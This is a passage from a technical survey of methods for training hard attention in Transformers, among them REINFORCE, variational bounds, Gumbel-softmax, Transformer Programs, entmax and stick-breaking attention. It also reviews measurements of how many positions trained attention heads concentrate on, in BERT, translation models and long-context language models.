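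This gradient estimate is correct on average, but a single draw can be far off. Take the scores (2, 1, 0) again, with softmax weights of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and suppose that reading the second position gives a loss of 10 and reading either of the others gives 10.5. The true gradient for the second score is −0.092, so training should raise that score slightly. If the head draws the second position, the estimate is +7.55, which would sharply lower the score of the best position. If it draws one of the others, the estimate is −2.57. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average −0.092, but each is more than 27 times as large as the true gradient, and one has the wrong sign.

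The noise arises because the estimator multiplies by the whole loss, although only the difference between 10 and 10.5 matters. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $B$ from the loss, which leaves the estimator's average unchanged because the bracket averages to zero. With a baseline of 10.38, the expected loss in this example, the two estimates become −0.285 and −0.030, and both have the right sign.

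Computing the expected loss takes a lot of computation, so *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* approximates it with the loss soft attention would have on the same input. The paper describes this baseline as necessary for adequate training, so even the sampled head needed a soft head alongside it. A baseline also can't help with positions the head never draws, and if the right position has a weight of 0.001, the head draws it only about once in a thousand times.

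### Exact sums and variational bounds

Evaluating every position instead of sampling one removes the sampling noise. The network runs the later layers once for each of the $T$ positions, then averages either the losses or the predicted probabilities. Vashisht and Ramaswamy studied both versions, called the hard loss and the marginal likelihood loss respectively. This multiplies the computation after the attention step by about $T$. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of heads, so eight heads that each choose among 100 positions have $10^{16}$ joint choices for a single query in one layer.

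Variational training uses a second network to choose better positions to sample. During training this inference network sees the correct output as well as the input, and it produces its own probabilities $q_j$ for the positions. With $\ell_j$ now standing for the negative log-probability of the correct output, the marginal likelihood loss has an upper bound:

$$-\log \sum_j \alpha_j e^{-\ell_j} \;\le\; \sum_j q_j \ell_j + \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{\alpha_j}$$

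The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the attention weights. Training lowers the right-hand side by adjusting both networks. The inference network learns which positions explain the correct output, and the attention head learns to predict those positions without access to that output. The inference network is not used at test time.

In the earlier example, two segments had equal weight, and the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. If $q$ equals the attention weights, the divergence is zero and the bound is the hard loss, 1.20. If $q$ is (0.9, 0.1), the two sums are 0.325 and 0.368, which add up to the marginal likelihood loss, 0.69. So hard training optimises a loose version of the same bound, and a good inference network tightens it.

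### Results on translation

*Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) compared these methods on German–English translation. The models were LSTMs with a single attention step per output word, so the results are historical evidence rather than a test of Transformers. All versions had the same architecture and number of parameters at test time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference translation, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with the reference, so higher is better. The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one position has all the weight.

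| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Marginal likelihood, exact sum | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Hard loss, exact sum | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Hard loss, one sample | 7.38 | 31.00 | 0.07 |
| Variational bound, exact sum | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |
| Variational bound, one sample | 6.17 | 33.30 | 0.52 |

Sampling accounts for little of hard attention's deficit. Replacing the exact sum with one sample lowered BLEU by 0.40 under the hard loss, while replacing the marginal likelihood with the hard loss, both computed exactly, lowered it by 1.89. The hard loss penalizes bad positions more heavily, and training with it concentrated attention almost entirely on single positions.

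The marginal likelihood and variational models assume that each output word depends on one input position, and they still beat soft attention in BLEU. Soft attention's lead therefore did not come from blending positions, which fits Hahn's premise that practitioners use soft attention because it is easy to train. Variational training also scored higher than soft attention on a larger English–German dataset, with 24.98 BLEU against 24.10. On questions about images, variational training with an exact sum scored 58.4 on the task's own accuracy measure, slightly below soft attention's 58.9, but exact marginal likelihood reached 60.3.

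At test time, all of these models except the soft one averaged the predictions from all positions rather than making a hard choice. When they used only the five positions with the most weight, the perplexity of the marginal likelihood model rose from 6.34 to 6.90. Hard training had already made the hard-trained models less accurate, but this restriction didn't change their perplexity.

The paper expresses doubt about applying the approach to Transformers. It estimates that the best translation models of the time used the equivalent of 150 attention queries per translated word, and combining the possible choices of so many heads is intractable.

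### Borrowing the gradient of a soft choice

The straight-through estimator avoids both sampling and sums. The network makes the hard choice when it computes its output, but the gradient calculation treats the choice as if it had been soft. A programmer can implement this in one line:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \text{hard}_j + \alpha_j - \text{stopgrad}(\alpha_j)$$

$\text{hard}_j$ is 1 for the chosen position and 0 for the others, and "stopgrad" marks a number that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel numerically, so the output is the same as hard attention's, but the middle term still has the softmax derivative. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this formula to select a fixed number of attention heads in a frozen model, and *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses the same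 method to choose logic gates and their connections.

In the earlier example with scores (2, 1, 0), values (0, 1, 0) and a correct output of 1, the straight-through gradients for the scores are 0.163, −0.185 and 0.022. At a step size of 1, the second position has the highest score after three steps, so the output jumps from 0 to 1.

The method works here because the later computation is so simple. In a deep network, the borrowed gradient uses the slope of the loss at the hard output to predict the effect of reading another position. This prediction can be wrong because reading another position is a large jump. The estimator therefore has little noise but can point in the wrong direction on average, an error called bias.

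Gumbel-softmax adds randomness, so that training tries different choices. For each position it draws a number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes the noise $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. It then applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$ to the noisy scores, a step that *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) writes as

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{s + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The position with the highest noisy score is an exact sample from the ordinary softmax probabilities. With scores (2, 1, 0), for example, the second position has the highest noisy score in about 24.5% of draws. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight moves to the position with the highest noisy score. The noise doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so ordinary backpropagation works at every positive temperature. *A Boltzmann-machine-enhanced Transformer For DNA Sequence Classification* (2026) describes the resulting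 gradient as low in variance but biased with respect to the truly discrete choice.

Training normally starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, and how quickly it falls can determine whether the model learns at all. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tested this on a model that learns small programs. In runs of 100,000 training steps, accuracy was 0% when the temperature reached its minimum after 1,000 steps, 41% when it did so after 5,000, and 100% after 10,000 or more. The model and data were the same in every run, so the failures came from training. Gumbel-softmax was also sensitive to its temperature in the translation experiments, where its perplexity was 6.51, somewhat worse than the 6.17 for REINFORCE with the soft baseline.

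### Transformers that turn into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, used Gumbel-softmax to train Transformers that can be converted into readable Python code. To make the conversion possible, they replaced each token's usual vector with a set of named variables. At first a token has two variables, its symbol and its position, and each attention head or feed-forward network adds another.

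A categorical head uses three discrete selectors, or gates, to pick the variables that serve as query, key and value. A table called the predicate then assigns one matching key value to each query value, for instance "a query at position 5 matches a key at position 4". This is unique hard attention, because the head reads exactly one position. If several positions match, it reads the closest, and if none match, it reads the first token.

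During training, each choice has a set of adjustable scores, which Gumbel-softmax turns into soft selections. The attention weights also go through Gumbel-softmax, and the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data. After training, Friedman and colleagues take the most probable option for every choice and switch to hard attention. They write each head as a function with one branch per query value, or per group of query values that share a match, and turn the feed-forward networks into lookup tables. The final classifier keeps its real-valued weights.

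Some of their models also have numerical heads, which can count because they add up a quantity over all matching positions. These heads don't fit the definition of unique hard attention. Friedman and colleagues also trained models without numerical heads, and those models are the better test of unique hard attention. The table shows the share of output tokens that the best models got right on inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks.

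| Task | With numerical heads (%) | Categorical heads only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.17 |
| Count each symbol (histogram) | 100.0 | 83.20 |
| Count symbols with equal frequency (double histogram) | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 64.13 |

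Unique hard attention alone was enough for four of the seven tasks and did worse on the three that depend on counting. The method also worked on short natural-language texts. A program with only categorical heads scored 76.1 on a standard measure for finding names in news sentences, against 70.5 for an ordinary Transformer of comparable size. The programs lost accuracy when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary size to 16. Ordinary Transformers also lost accuracy on most tasks, but in the hardest setting the programs scored more than 50 percentage points lower.

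To find out why, they tested string reversal at this larger size, for which they could write a perfect two-layer program by hand. Trained from random starting values, the model reached about 24% accuracy. They then set some parts to the known solution and trained the rest. With both attention layers and the inputs to the feed-forward network set by hand, three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When the model also had to learn the inputs to the feed-forward network, accuracy was still about 95%. When it had to learn the second attention layer's predicate instead, accuracy was between 18.5% and 40.3%.

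The architecture could express the solution in every case, so the difficulty was in optimising the attention choices. Some were harder to optimise than others, since one run found the first layer's predicate and reached 99.1%.

### From a soft model to a hard one

Training can also find a good soft model that stops working once its choices become hard. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, tested for this by evaluating the soft model, the hard network and the extracted Python code separately. They trained 2,160 baseline models on the seven tasks above and two versions of addition. They also measured sequence accuracy, a stricter measure that counts an answer only if every token is correct. For frequency ranking, the best baseline got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers.

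The clearest case is adding one- or two-digit numbers. After 71 passes through the data, one soft model got the complete answer right 90.50% of the time. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from that checkpoint, and it got 14.16% of 5,000 examples right. The program was scored slightly more leniently, ignoring filler positions that the model's score included, so the difference in scoring can't explain the drop.

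The soft model had learned to use mixtures. A head might take 60% of its input from one variable and 40% from another, and the later layers had adapted to that mixture. Choosing only the first variable removes the other 40%, and the resulting error carries through all the later layers. If the run used the default schedule, the temperature at that checkpoint was still about 1.3, so training had not yet forced the heads to stop mixing variables.

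Continued training let the network adapt to sharper choices as the temperature fell, and after 500 passes the hard model reached 56.12%. This is far above the 14.16% from hardening the early checkpoint at once, but still 34 points below the soft peak. The best addition model in the study, which had a different random starting point and a shorter run, ended at 76.30%.

Lee and colleagues used extra training data for the double histogram task and ran the training five times, changing only the random starting point. All five runs passed 99.89% sequence accuracy while their choices were soft, but their final scores with hard choices varied widely: 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. One run kept its full accuracy, so the task doesn't require soft choices, but the other four lost accuracy in the change from soft to hard.

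The best baselines scored 100% on the test samples for sorting and the simple histogram. These tasks are small enough to check every possible input, and doing so revealed a few errors. Sorting models trained in the ordinary way failed on 4 to 20 of 19,530 inputs. One program, given six copies of the number 3, changed the first of them to a 1.

A separate histogram model failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, all with a symbol that occurred six or seven times. The training data, rather than hard attention, caused these failures. It contained few or no examples of such high counts, and after Lee and colleagues added some, all five retrained models were correct on every input. Sorting was harder to fix. After about 30 retraining runs, only one of five models trained with the best recipe passed the full check.

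Transformer Programs make hard choices about which variables to read and what the feed-forward networks output, as well as where to attend. The fall from 90.50% to 14.16% is the combined effect of all these choices. Lee and colleagues didn't harden the attention weights on their own, so these results don't isolate the effect of hard attention.

Changes to the training method haven't solved the problem so far. *Weights to Code* (2026), which trains a similar "Discrete Transformer", reports that Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in poor solutions. The paper instead uses a gradual transition during training to sparsemax, a function that can give exact zeros. Lee and colleagues tried the same transition on frequency ranking, but they also changed the attention heads and the embeddings. Average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, and we can't tell whether the transition caused the fall.

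### Weights that can be exactly zero

Sparsemax belongs to a family of functions called entmax, which replace the softmax permanently, in training and in use. With a parameter $a$ greater than 1, the weights are

$$\alpha_j = \big[(a-1)\,s_j - t\,\big]_+^{1/(a-1)}$$

The subscript plus means that negative numbers become zero, and $t$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. Sparsemax is the case $a = 2$, and as $a$ approaches 1 the function becomes the softmax.

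For scores (2, 0.5, 0), entmax with $a = 1.5$ gives the weights (0.950, 0.050, 0), while sparsemax gives (1, 0, 0). If the second position is the right one to read, sparsemax gives its score no gradient, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 1 and a small change leaves the weight at zero. With $a = 1.5$, the second position has a nonzero weight and gets a gradient. These functions therefore keep a training signal among the positions they read but lose it for the positions they exclude.

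Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained small Transformers with $a = 1.5$ on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. Because scores tend to spread out as sequences get longer, which can make a fixed entmax exclude too many positions, they also tested an adaptive version in which each head learns how to rescale its scores with length. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers on two tasks. In the recall task, the model must find the value paired with a given key.

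| Attention | Recall, 64 times longer | Recall, 256 times | Recall, 1,024 times | Sorting, 2 times | Sorting, 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Softmax, scores scaled with length | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Entmax, fixed | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 99.3 | 57.8 |
| Entmax, adaptive | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 79.7 |

At the training length, every version scored between 99.9% and 100%, so the exact zeros didn't prevent learning. Beyond that length, fixed entmax was much better than softmax at sorting but worse at recall on inputs up to 256 times the training length.

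The same paper reports language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On common tests with short texts, all versions performed about equally well. In a simple search for a hidden item in texts of 16,000 tokens, the model with softmax found it 0.8% of the time, the one with fixed entmax 1.2% and the one with adaptive entmax 97.4%. Softmax with scores scaled by length reached 75.2%, even though it gives no token a weight of exactly zero, so the rescaling probably accounts for much of the improvement on this test.

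Entmax attention usually keeps several positions and gives them unequal weights, so it isn't hard attention in either of the theoretical senses. Like hard attention, though, it can give most positions no influence. Transformers with this property train well at a moderate size.

### Favouring the most recent match

Stick-breaking attention comes closer to unique hard attention. Each earlier position gets a score between 0 and 1, and the head works backwards from the most recent one. That position takes a share of the total weight equal to its score, the next takes its share of what remains, and so on:

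$$\alpha_{ij} = s_{ij} \prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1} (1 - s_{ik}), \quad j < i$$

If the scores of three earlier positions, from oldest to newest, are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, their weights are 0.288, 0.08 and 0.6. The weights don't have to sum to 1, and here they sum to 0.968. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the head attends only to the most recent position with a score of 1, as rightmost unique hard attention would.

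*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tested this on planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The models read a sequence of actions and had to judge whether each action was possible at that point. Whether a block can be picked up, for example, depends on the most recent earlier action that affected it, so the task suits stick-breaking.

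A Transformer with stick-breaking attention and two with softmax attention all classified at least 99.4% of the training sequences without any errors. On longer sequences, the stick-breaking model scored 95.8% to 99.9% across five types of problem, while the softmax models scored 23.7% to 57.8%.

Position encodings may explain part of the difference between the softmax and stick-breaking models. Only the softmax models had them, and they often work badly beyond the training length. In the recall experiments by Vasylenko and colleagues, where half the heads had no position encoding and the rest had a simple bias toward recent tokens, softmax scored 97.8% on sequences 64 times longer than in training.

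Núñez-Molina and colleagues also built a more constrained model, the STRIPS Transformer. It has one layer, with one head for each fact about the world, and its parameters encode which actions need, change or undo each fact. After training, they round every parameter to 0 or 1, and the stick-breaking heads then behave exactly like unique hard attention.

In one setting with eight blocks, the rounded network correctly classified 98.2% of the training sequences and 90.4% of longer ones. Rounding ruined the addition program but not this model. The model was still harder to train than the ordinary Transformer with stick-breaking attention, and its results varied more between runs. Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that some setting of its parameters is always correct, and they suspect that the optimisation causes these problems.

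### Is training hard attention infeasible?

In the limitations section of *Unique Hard Attention*, a theoretical paper, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) state that because hard attention is discrete, "training UHATs in practice is infeasible". They offer no experiments to support this. The claim is correct for plain gradient descent through a hard choice, because the queries and keys receive no training signal.

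The claim is too strong as a statement about all training methods. The Transformer Programs with only categorical heads are unique-hard-attention Transformers once their choices are fixed, and they reached more than 99% token accuracy on four tasks. The rounded STRIPS Transformer is another example. Both were soft during training and hard only when finished, but the theorems concern the finished model.

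These successes were on a small scale, however. The algorithmic tasks had inputs of 16 tokens or fewer, the language tasks used sentences of at most 64 words, and the STRIPS Transformer has a single layer designed for one kind of problem. Friedman and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steeply between sizes 8 and 16. These results suggest that training unique hard attention is possible but unreliable in small Transformers, and that the known methods get worse quickly as the task grows.

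The string-reversal experiment supports the premise in Hahn's argument that hard attention is difficult to train, because training couldn't find attention choices that were known to exist. In the addition experiment, training found a good soft model that depended on mixtures. This counts against assuming that a trained soft model will behave like its hard counterpart, at least when training has done nothing to make its choices sharp. Ordinary Transformers have no falling temperature to sharpen their attention, so only measurement can show whether their heads concentrate anyway.

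## How many positions trained heads attend to

Hahn's second claim is that attention in trained Transformers often concentrates on one or a few positions. The claim relies on two 2019 studies, which tested models on single sentences and short passages. Newer measurements cover language models with contexts of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. How concentrated attention appears depends on the model, the text and the measure of concentration. Common measures can rank the same two heads in opposite order.

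### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of how many positions a head attends to is its largest attention weight. This weight is 1 if the head attends to a single position and $1/N$ if it spreads its attention evenly over $N$ positions.

Entropy takes all the weights into account:

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

The entropy $H$ of a head's attention weights, measured in nats, is zero when one position has all the weight and $\ln N$ when $N$ positions share it equally. The exponential $e^H$ is easier to interpret, as an effective number of positions. A head that divides its weight equally among ten positions has an entropy of 2.30 nats and an effective number of 10.

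Coverage is the number of positions needed to reach a given share of the weight, counting from the largest weight down. *SPARTA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a chip design that reads only the smallest set of positions with, say, 90% of the weight. Another method needs less computation because it compares each position only with the top one. *Faster Than Flash* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) keeps every position whose score is within 5 of the highest, so each kept position has at least $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%, of the largest weight.

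The table compares three invented heads, each with 1,001 visible positions. Head A gives half its weight to one position and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,000. Head B divides its weight equally among ten positions and gives the others practically nothing. Head C is like head A but gives 90% of its weight to the top position.

| Measure | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
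| Largest weight | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Entropy (nats) | 4.15 | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| Effective number of positions | 63 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Positions for 75% of the weight | 501 | 8 | 1 |
| Positions for 90% | 801 | 9 | 1 |
| Positions for 95% | 901 | 10 | 501 |
| Positions with at least 0.67% of the top weight | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Head A is more concentrated than head B when measured by largest weight, but much less concentrated when measured by entropy or coverage, because half its weight is spread over a thousand positions. Each of those positions has only 0.1% of the largest weight, so a count based on comparison with the top position gives 1 for head A and leaves out half the weight. The coverage count for head C depends on the threshold. One position covers 90% of the weight, but covering 95% takes 501 positions.

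Unique hard attention always has an effective number of 1. Average-hard attention can have any effective number, and its entropy is highest when all positions have the same score, as in a head that computes the share of 1s in a bit string. Broad attention is therefore evidence against the unique-hard model but not necessarily against the average-hard one. A broad head fits the average-hard model only if it gives equal weight to every position it reads, and none of these measures tests for that.

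Some researchers divide the entropy by $\ln N$ so that it ranges from 0 to 1 at every length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses this version by default. It measures concentration relative to the length of the text, so a head that attends equally to ten positions scores 0.47 in a text of 128 tokens and 0.22 in one of 32,000. The same paper averages the weights of all heads in a layer before it computes the entropy, which makes attention look broader. If two heads each attend to only one position, and the positions differ, each head has an effective number of 1, but their averaged weights have an effective number of 2.

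### Attention in BERT

BERT is a Transformer trained to fill in missing words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in its "base" version (12 layers of 12 heads) on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. Each passage has two parts, and BERT adds a classification token at the start and a separator token after each part.

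On average, four heads gave more than half their weight to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Other heads, especially in the lower layers, attended very broadly. They typically gave at most 10% of their weight to any single word, which spread it over at least ten words. Clark and colleagues compare the output of such a head to an unordered bag of the sentence's vectors. Some heads in the first layer were particularly broad.

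In most of BERT's layers, attention from the classification token had about the same average entropy as attention in general. In the last layer, however, its average entropy was 3.89 nats, an effective number of about 49 positions. BERT uses this token to predict whether the second part of the passage really follows the first, so it makes sense that the token would collect information from the whole passage.

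Much of the concentrated attention went to the separators. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half of the weight, whereas uniform attention would give two tokens out of 128 less than 2%. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply. For example, one head connects direct objects with their verbs, and for words other than nouns it mostly attends to a separator. A position that receives much of the weight but adds little to the output is called an attention sink.

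Clark and colleagues also checked whether the word with the most weight was the grammatically relevant one. In the best head for direct objects, the object gave the most weight to its verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. But a word can get the most weight with only 0.1, so high accuracy doesn't show that the head attends to only one position.

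The nine neighbour heads and the attention to separators support the claim Hahn cites this study for. But the study also found heads that attend broadly, and it didn't report what share of all heads concentrate their attention on a few positions. And low entropy doesn't always mean that a head is attending to the one word relevant to its function, because it may be concentrating on a separator when that function doesn't apply to the input.

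### Attention in translation models

Hahn's other source is *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), in which Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied translation from English into Russian, German and French. They focused on the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. The encoder had six layers of eight heads each. They defined a head's "confidence" as the average, over many tokens, of its largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol. To measure a head's importance, they traced the predicted word's score back through the network and assigned each head a share of it.

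The two measures agreed reasonably well, and the important heads had three main functions:

- Positional heads put their largest weight on the word directly before or directly after the current one at least 90% of the time. Their confidence exceeded 0.8 in every language pair.
- Syntactic heads pointed to a grammatically related word. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for one such relation pointed from an object to its verb 84% of the time, compared with 46% for a rule that always picks the most common distance.
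- A rare-word head in the first layer pointed to the least frequent words in the sentence. In the subtitle model it chose the rarest word in 66% of the sentences tested, and one of the two rarest in 83%.

The positional heads fit Hahn's claim that the most important heads "clearly focus on a few positions". The rare-word head fits it less well, because it was by far the most important head in its layer but had low confidence. It could still be focusing on a few words, since three equal weights would give a confidence of 0.33. But its low confidence makes it a poor match for unique hard attention, even though the word with the largest weight is often the right one.

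The sentences were also short, averaging 24 tokens in the main English–Russian dataset and 8 in the subtitles. Uniform attention over eight tokens already gives each one 12.5% of the weight. The study therefore shows that some heads pick one word out of a sentence, which is easier than picking one out of a long document.

### Removing the other heads

If the focused heads are the important ones, a model should still work without most of the others. Voita and colleagues tested this by multiplying each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate and continuing to train the model with a penalty for open gates. With the gates of only 10 of the 48 encoder heads still open, the English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. On subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads left. Heads with a clear positional or syntactic function were the last to be removed.

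They then put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. Removing all but 26 heads lowered the score from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41, which suggests that the removed heads had helped during training.

In these experiments the remaining heads could adapt. Voita and colleagues saw some positional heads start to track syntactic relations as other heads were removed. The results show that a retrained model doesn't need the diffuse heads, but those heads may still have contributed to the original model.

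Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining from a larger translation model and from a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. When they removed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time, only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those improved it. When they removed many heads together, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that.

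A head can be unnecessary on its own and still matter as part of a group. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the loss was to them, not by how concentrated their attention was, so the heads they removed weren't necessarily the diffuse ones. Their results still make it harder to argue that a theory can ignore most heads because each contributes little. For the Transformers of 2019, the positional heads support Hahn's third claim well, the rare-word head is an exception, and there is no proof that the remaining heads are negligible before retraining.

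### Language models with long contexts

Most of the recent measurements come from work on making language models faster. A model that generates text stores a key and a value for every earlier token and rereads them all for each new token. Skipping positions with little attention weight saves time and memory, so engineers want to know how few positions hold most of the weight.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, assembled from Wikipedia articles. For the last token of each text, it counted how many positions were needed to make up 75% of each head's attention weight. Only a small number were, especially in deeper layers, while the first layer spread its weight more widely. In a separate test on texts of 1,000 tokens, attention entropy was low in all layers and fell considerably after the first. Clark and colleagues likewise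 found BERT's broadest heads in its early layers.

A 75% threshold is lenient, however, because a head can reach it with one position and still have a quarter of its weight scattered across the rest of the text. Attention sinks also lower the count. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the average attention entropy of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model was 1.21 nats (about 3 positions) with the first token included and 2.61 nats (about 14 positions) without it.

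Even these conversions are rough, because the exponential of an average entropy can be far from the number of positions that any one head attends to. If one head attends to a single position and another attends equally to 1,000, their average entropy is 3.45 nats, which converts to about 32 positions.

*HyQuant* (Ding, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention weight the highest-scoring positions held in two model families. It ranked positions "globally", apparently by the attention they received across the text rather than separately for each query.

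| Positions counted | Llama-3.1-8B (% of weight) | Qwen3-8B (% of weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.83 | 47.30 |
| Top 5% | 64.09 | 54.10 |
| Top 5% and a local window of 128 tokens | 85.63 | 82.53 |

The top 1% of positions held about half the attention weight, and the next 4% added only 5 to 7 percentage points. Including a short stretch of neighbouring text raised the share much more, by 22 and 28 points. Attention in these models therefore goes mainly to a small set of positions that many queries attend to and to the text just before the current token. Liu and colleagues rely on the same pattern when they estimate a head's highest score from only the first and the most recent tokens.

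This attention is strongly concentrated, but it differs from that of a head that finds the one relevant position in the text. Some of the weight goes to sinks, some is spread over recent tokens, and between 14% and 17% goes to other positions.

### Differences between heads, layers and queries

Averages hide large differences in how many positions individual heads attend to. Zhou and colleagues calculated the median number of tokens that each head needed to cover 90% of its weight in BitCPM-3B, a language model whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, this number varied by three orders of magnitude between heads. Since a head can attend to no fewer than one position and no more than 32,000, the narrowest heads must have needed at most about 32 positions and the broadest at least about 1,000. Some heads in the model might therefore resemble hard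 attention, but the broadest clearly don't resemble unique hard attention.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 extracts of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention weight went to sinks, which in this study include the first 64 positions, line breaks and any position with more than 5% of the extract's total weight. The share varied by layer, from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2.

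Of the weight that didn't go to sinks, 52.5% went to the current token and the 64 before it. Among tokens further back, content words received 18.4% and function words 17.3%. The previous token, the target of the most confident heads in the translation models, received 8.1%.

Oskin also sorted the attention weight outside the sinks into twelve categories, such as attention to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current word. By this standard, 1,005 of the 1,024 heads were "diffuse", and the median head's main category accounted for only 23% of that weight. This result describes how varied a head's attention is over many queries, so a head that attended to exactly one position each time, sometimes the previous word and sometimes a distant one, could also count as diffuse. The census is therefore better evidence against each head having one fixed function than against concentrated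 attention for any single query.

A few heads behaved somewhat like a lookup. Oskin selected 16 heads that read from an earlier occurrence of the current word. Copying whatever followed that occurrence improved predictions of the next token more than any copying rule that didn't use attention. When Oskin repeated the selection on the other half of the novels, 13 of the 16 heads were the same, all in layers 15 to 22.

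The number of positions a head attends to also changes from one query to the next. In *DisSparse*, Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) counted the tokens that mattered at each step while Llama-3.1-8B generated answers about long stories. The number varied substantially between layers and between steps. Within a single layer, it also differed between heads at the same step and between steps for the same head.

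Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, found a sharper division between heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The entropy of "rigid" heads stayed below 0.00001 nats throughout a text, while the entropy of "dynamic" heads rose and fell. If the entropy were that low at each position, the largest attention weight would be above 0.999999, which is in practice unique hard attention.

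But Xu and colleagues compute entropy on a compressed version of the attention matrix. They replace each segment of text with the largest and smallest entries of its query and key vectors, which can produce more extreme scores than any real token would. They also compute the entropy over segments, not individual tokens. The rigid heads may therefore be less sharp over tokens than these figures indicate. The same head could also be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so a list of "hard" heads from one set of texts may not hold for others.

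### A small share of a long text

Engineers usually report concentration as a share of the context, while Hahn's claim is about the number of positions. The difference hardly matters in a sentence of 24 tokens, where even 10% is only two or three tokens. But 1% is 40 positions in a text of 4,000 tokens and 10,000 in a text of a million. In Ding and colleagues' measurements, the top 1% of positions held only about half of the attention weight. In a text of 32,000 tokens, that 1% would be about 320 positions.

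*You Only Index Once* (2026) describes a model that selects one set of tokens for several layers to use. When the model selected one token in 16, the set contained 2,048 tokens and captured roughly 80% of the weight that full attention would assign, leaving about a fifth on other tokens. Because the layers share the set, the best 2,048 tokens for each head would probably capture more.

Broad attention also appears when the task is to find one item. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) examined models with 0.6 billion parameters as they began to answer questions about an item hidden in 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. On average, the 10,000 positions with the most weight held most of the total attention weight. The 10,000 figure was a rough cutoff, so fewer positions might also have held most of the weight.

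Further training on long texts lowered the average entropy in these models and improved retrieval. But models with 256 and 512 numbers per head had different retrieval scores despite similar entropy. According to the paper, low entropy doesn't show whether a head attends to relevant positions.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues provide evidence on how the number of attended positions changes with text length. Their system divides the text into blocks of 16 tokens and loads enough blocks to cover a fixed share of the attention weight. With a target of 85%, LongChat-7B needed an average of 133 blocks, or about 2,100 tokens, across eight collections of documents. The averages ranged from 68 blocks for questions about scientific papers to 246 for questions about long stories.

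These counts overestimate the number of important positions, because the system loads a whole block even if only one token in it is important. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, selecting tokens by block took about twice as many tokens as selecting them individually. If the same ratio applied to LongChat-7B, its average would still be about 1,000 tokens.

In the Qwen2.5-7B results, documents of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens needed 91 blocks on average, and documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens needed 139. The number of blocks rose by about half, but the share of the text they covered fell from about 12% to 9%, using the middle of each range as the document length. The two groups contained different documents (27 in the shorter group and 89 in the longer), so differences in content may account for part of the increase in blocks.

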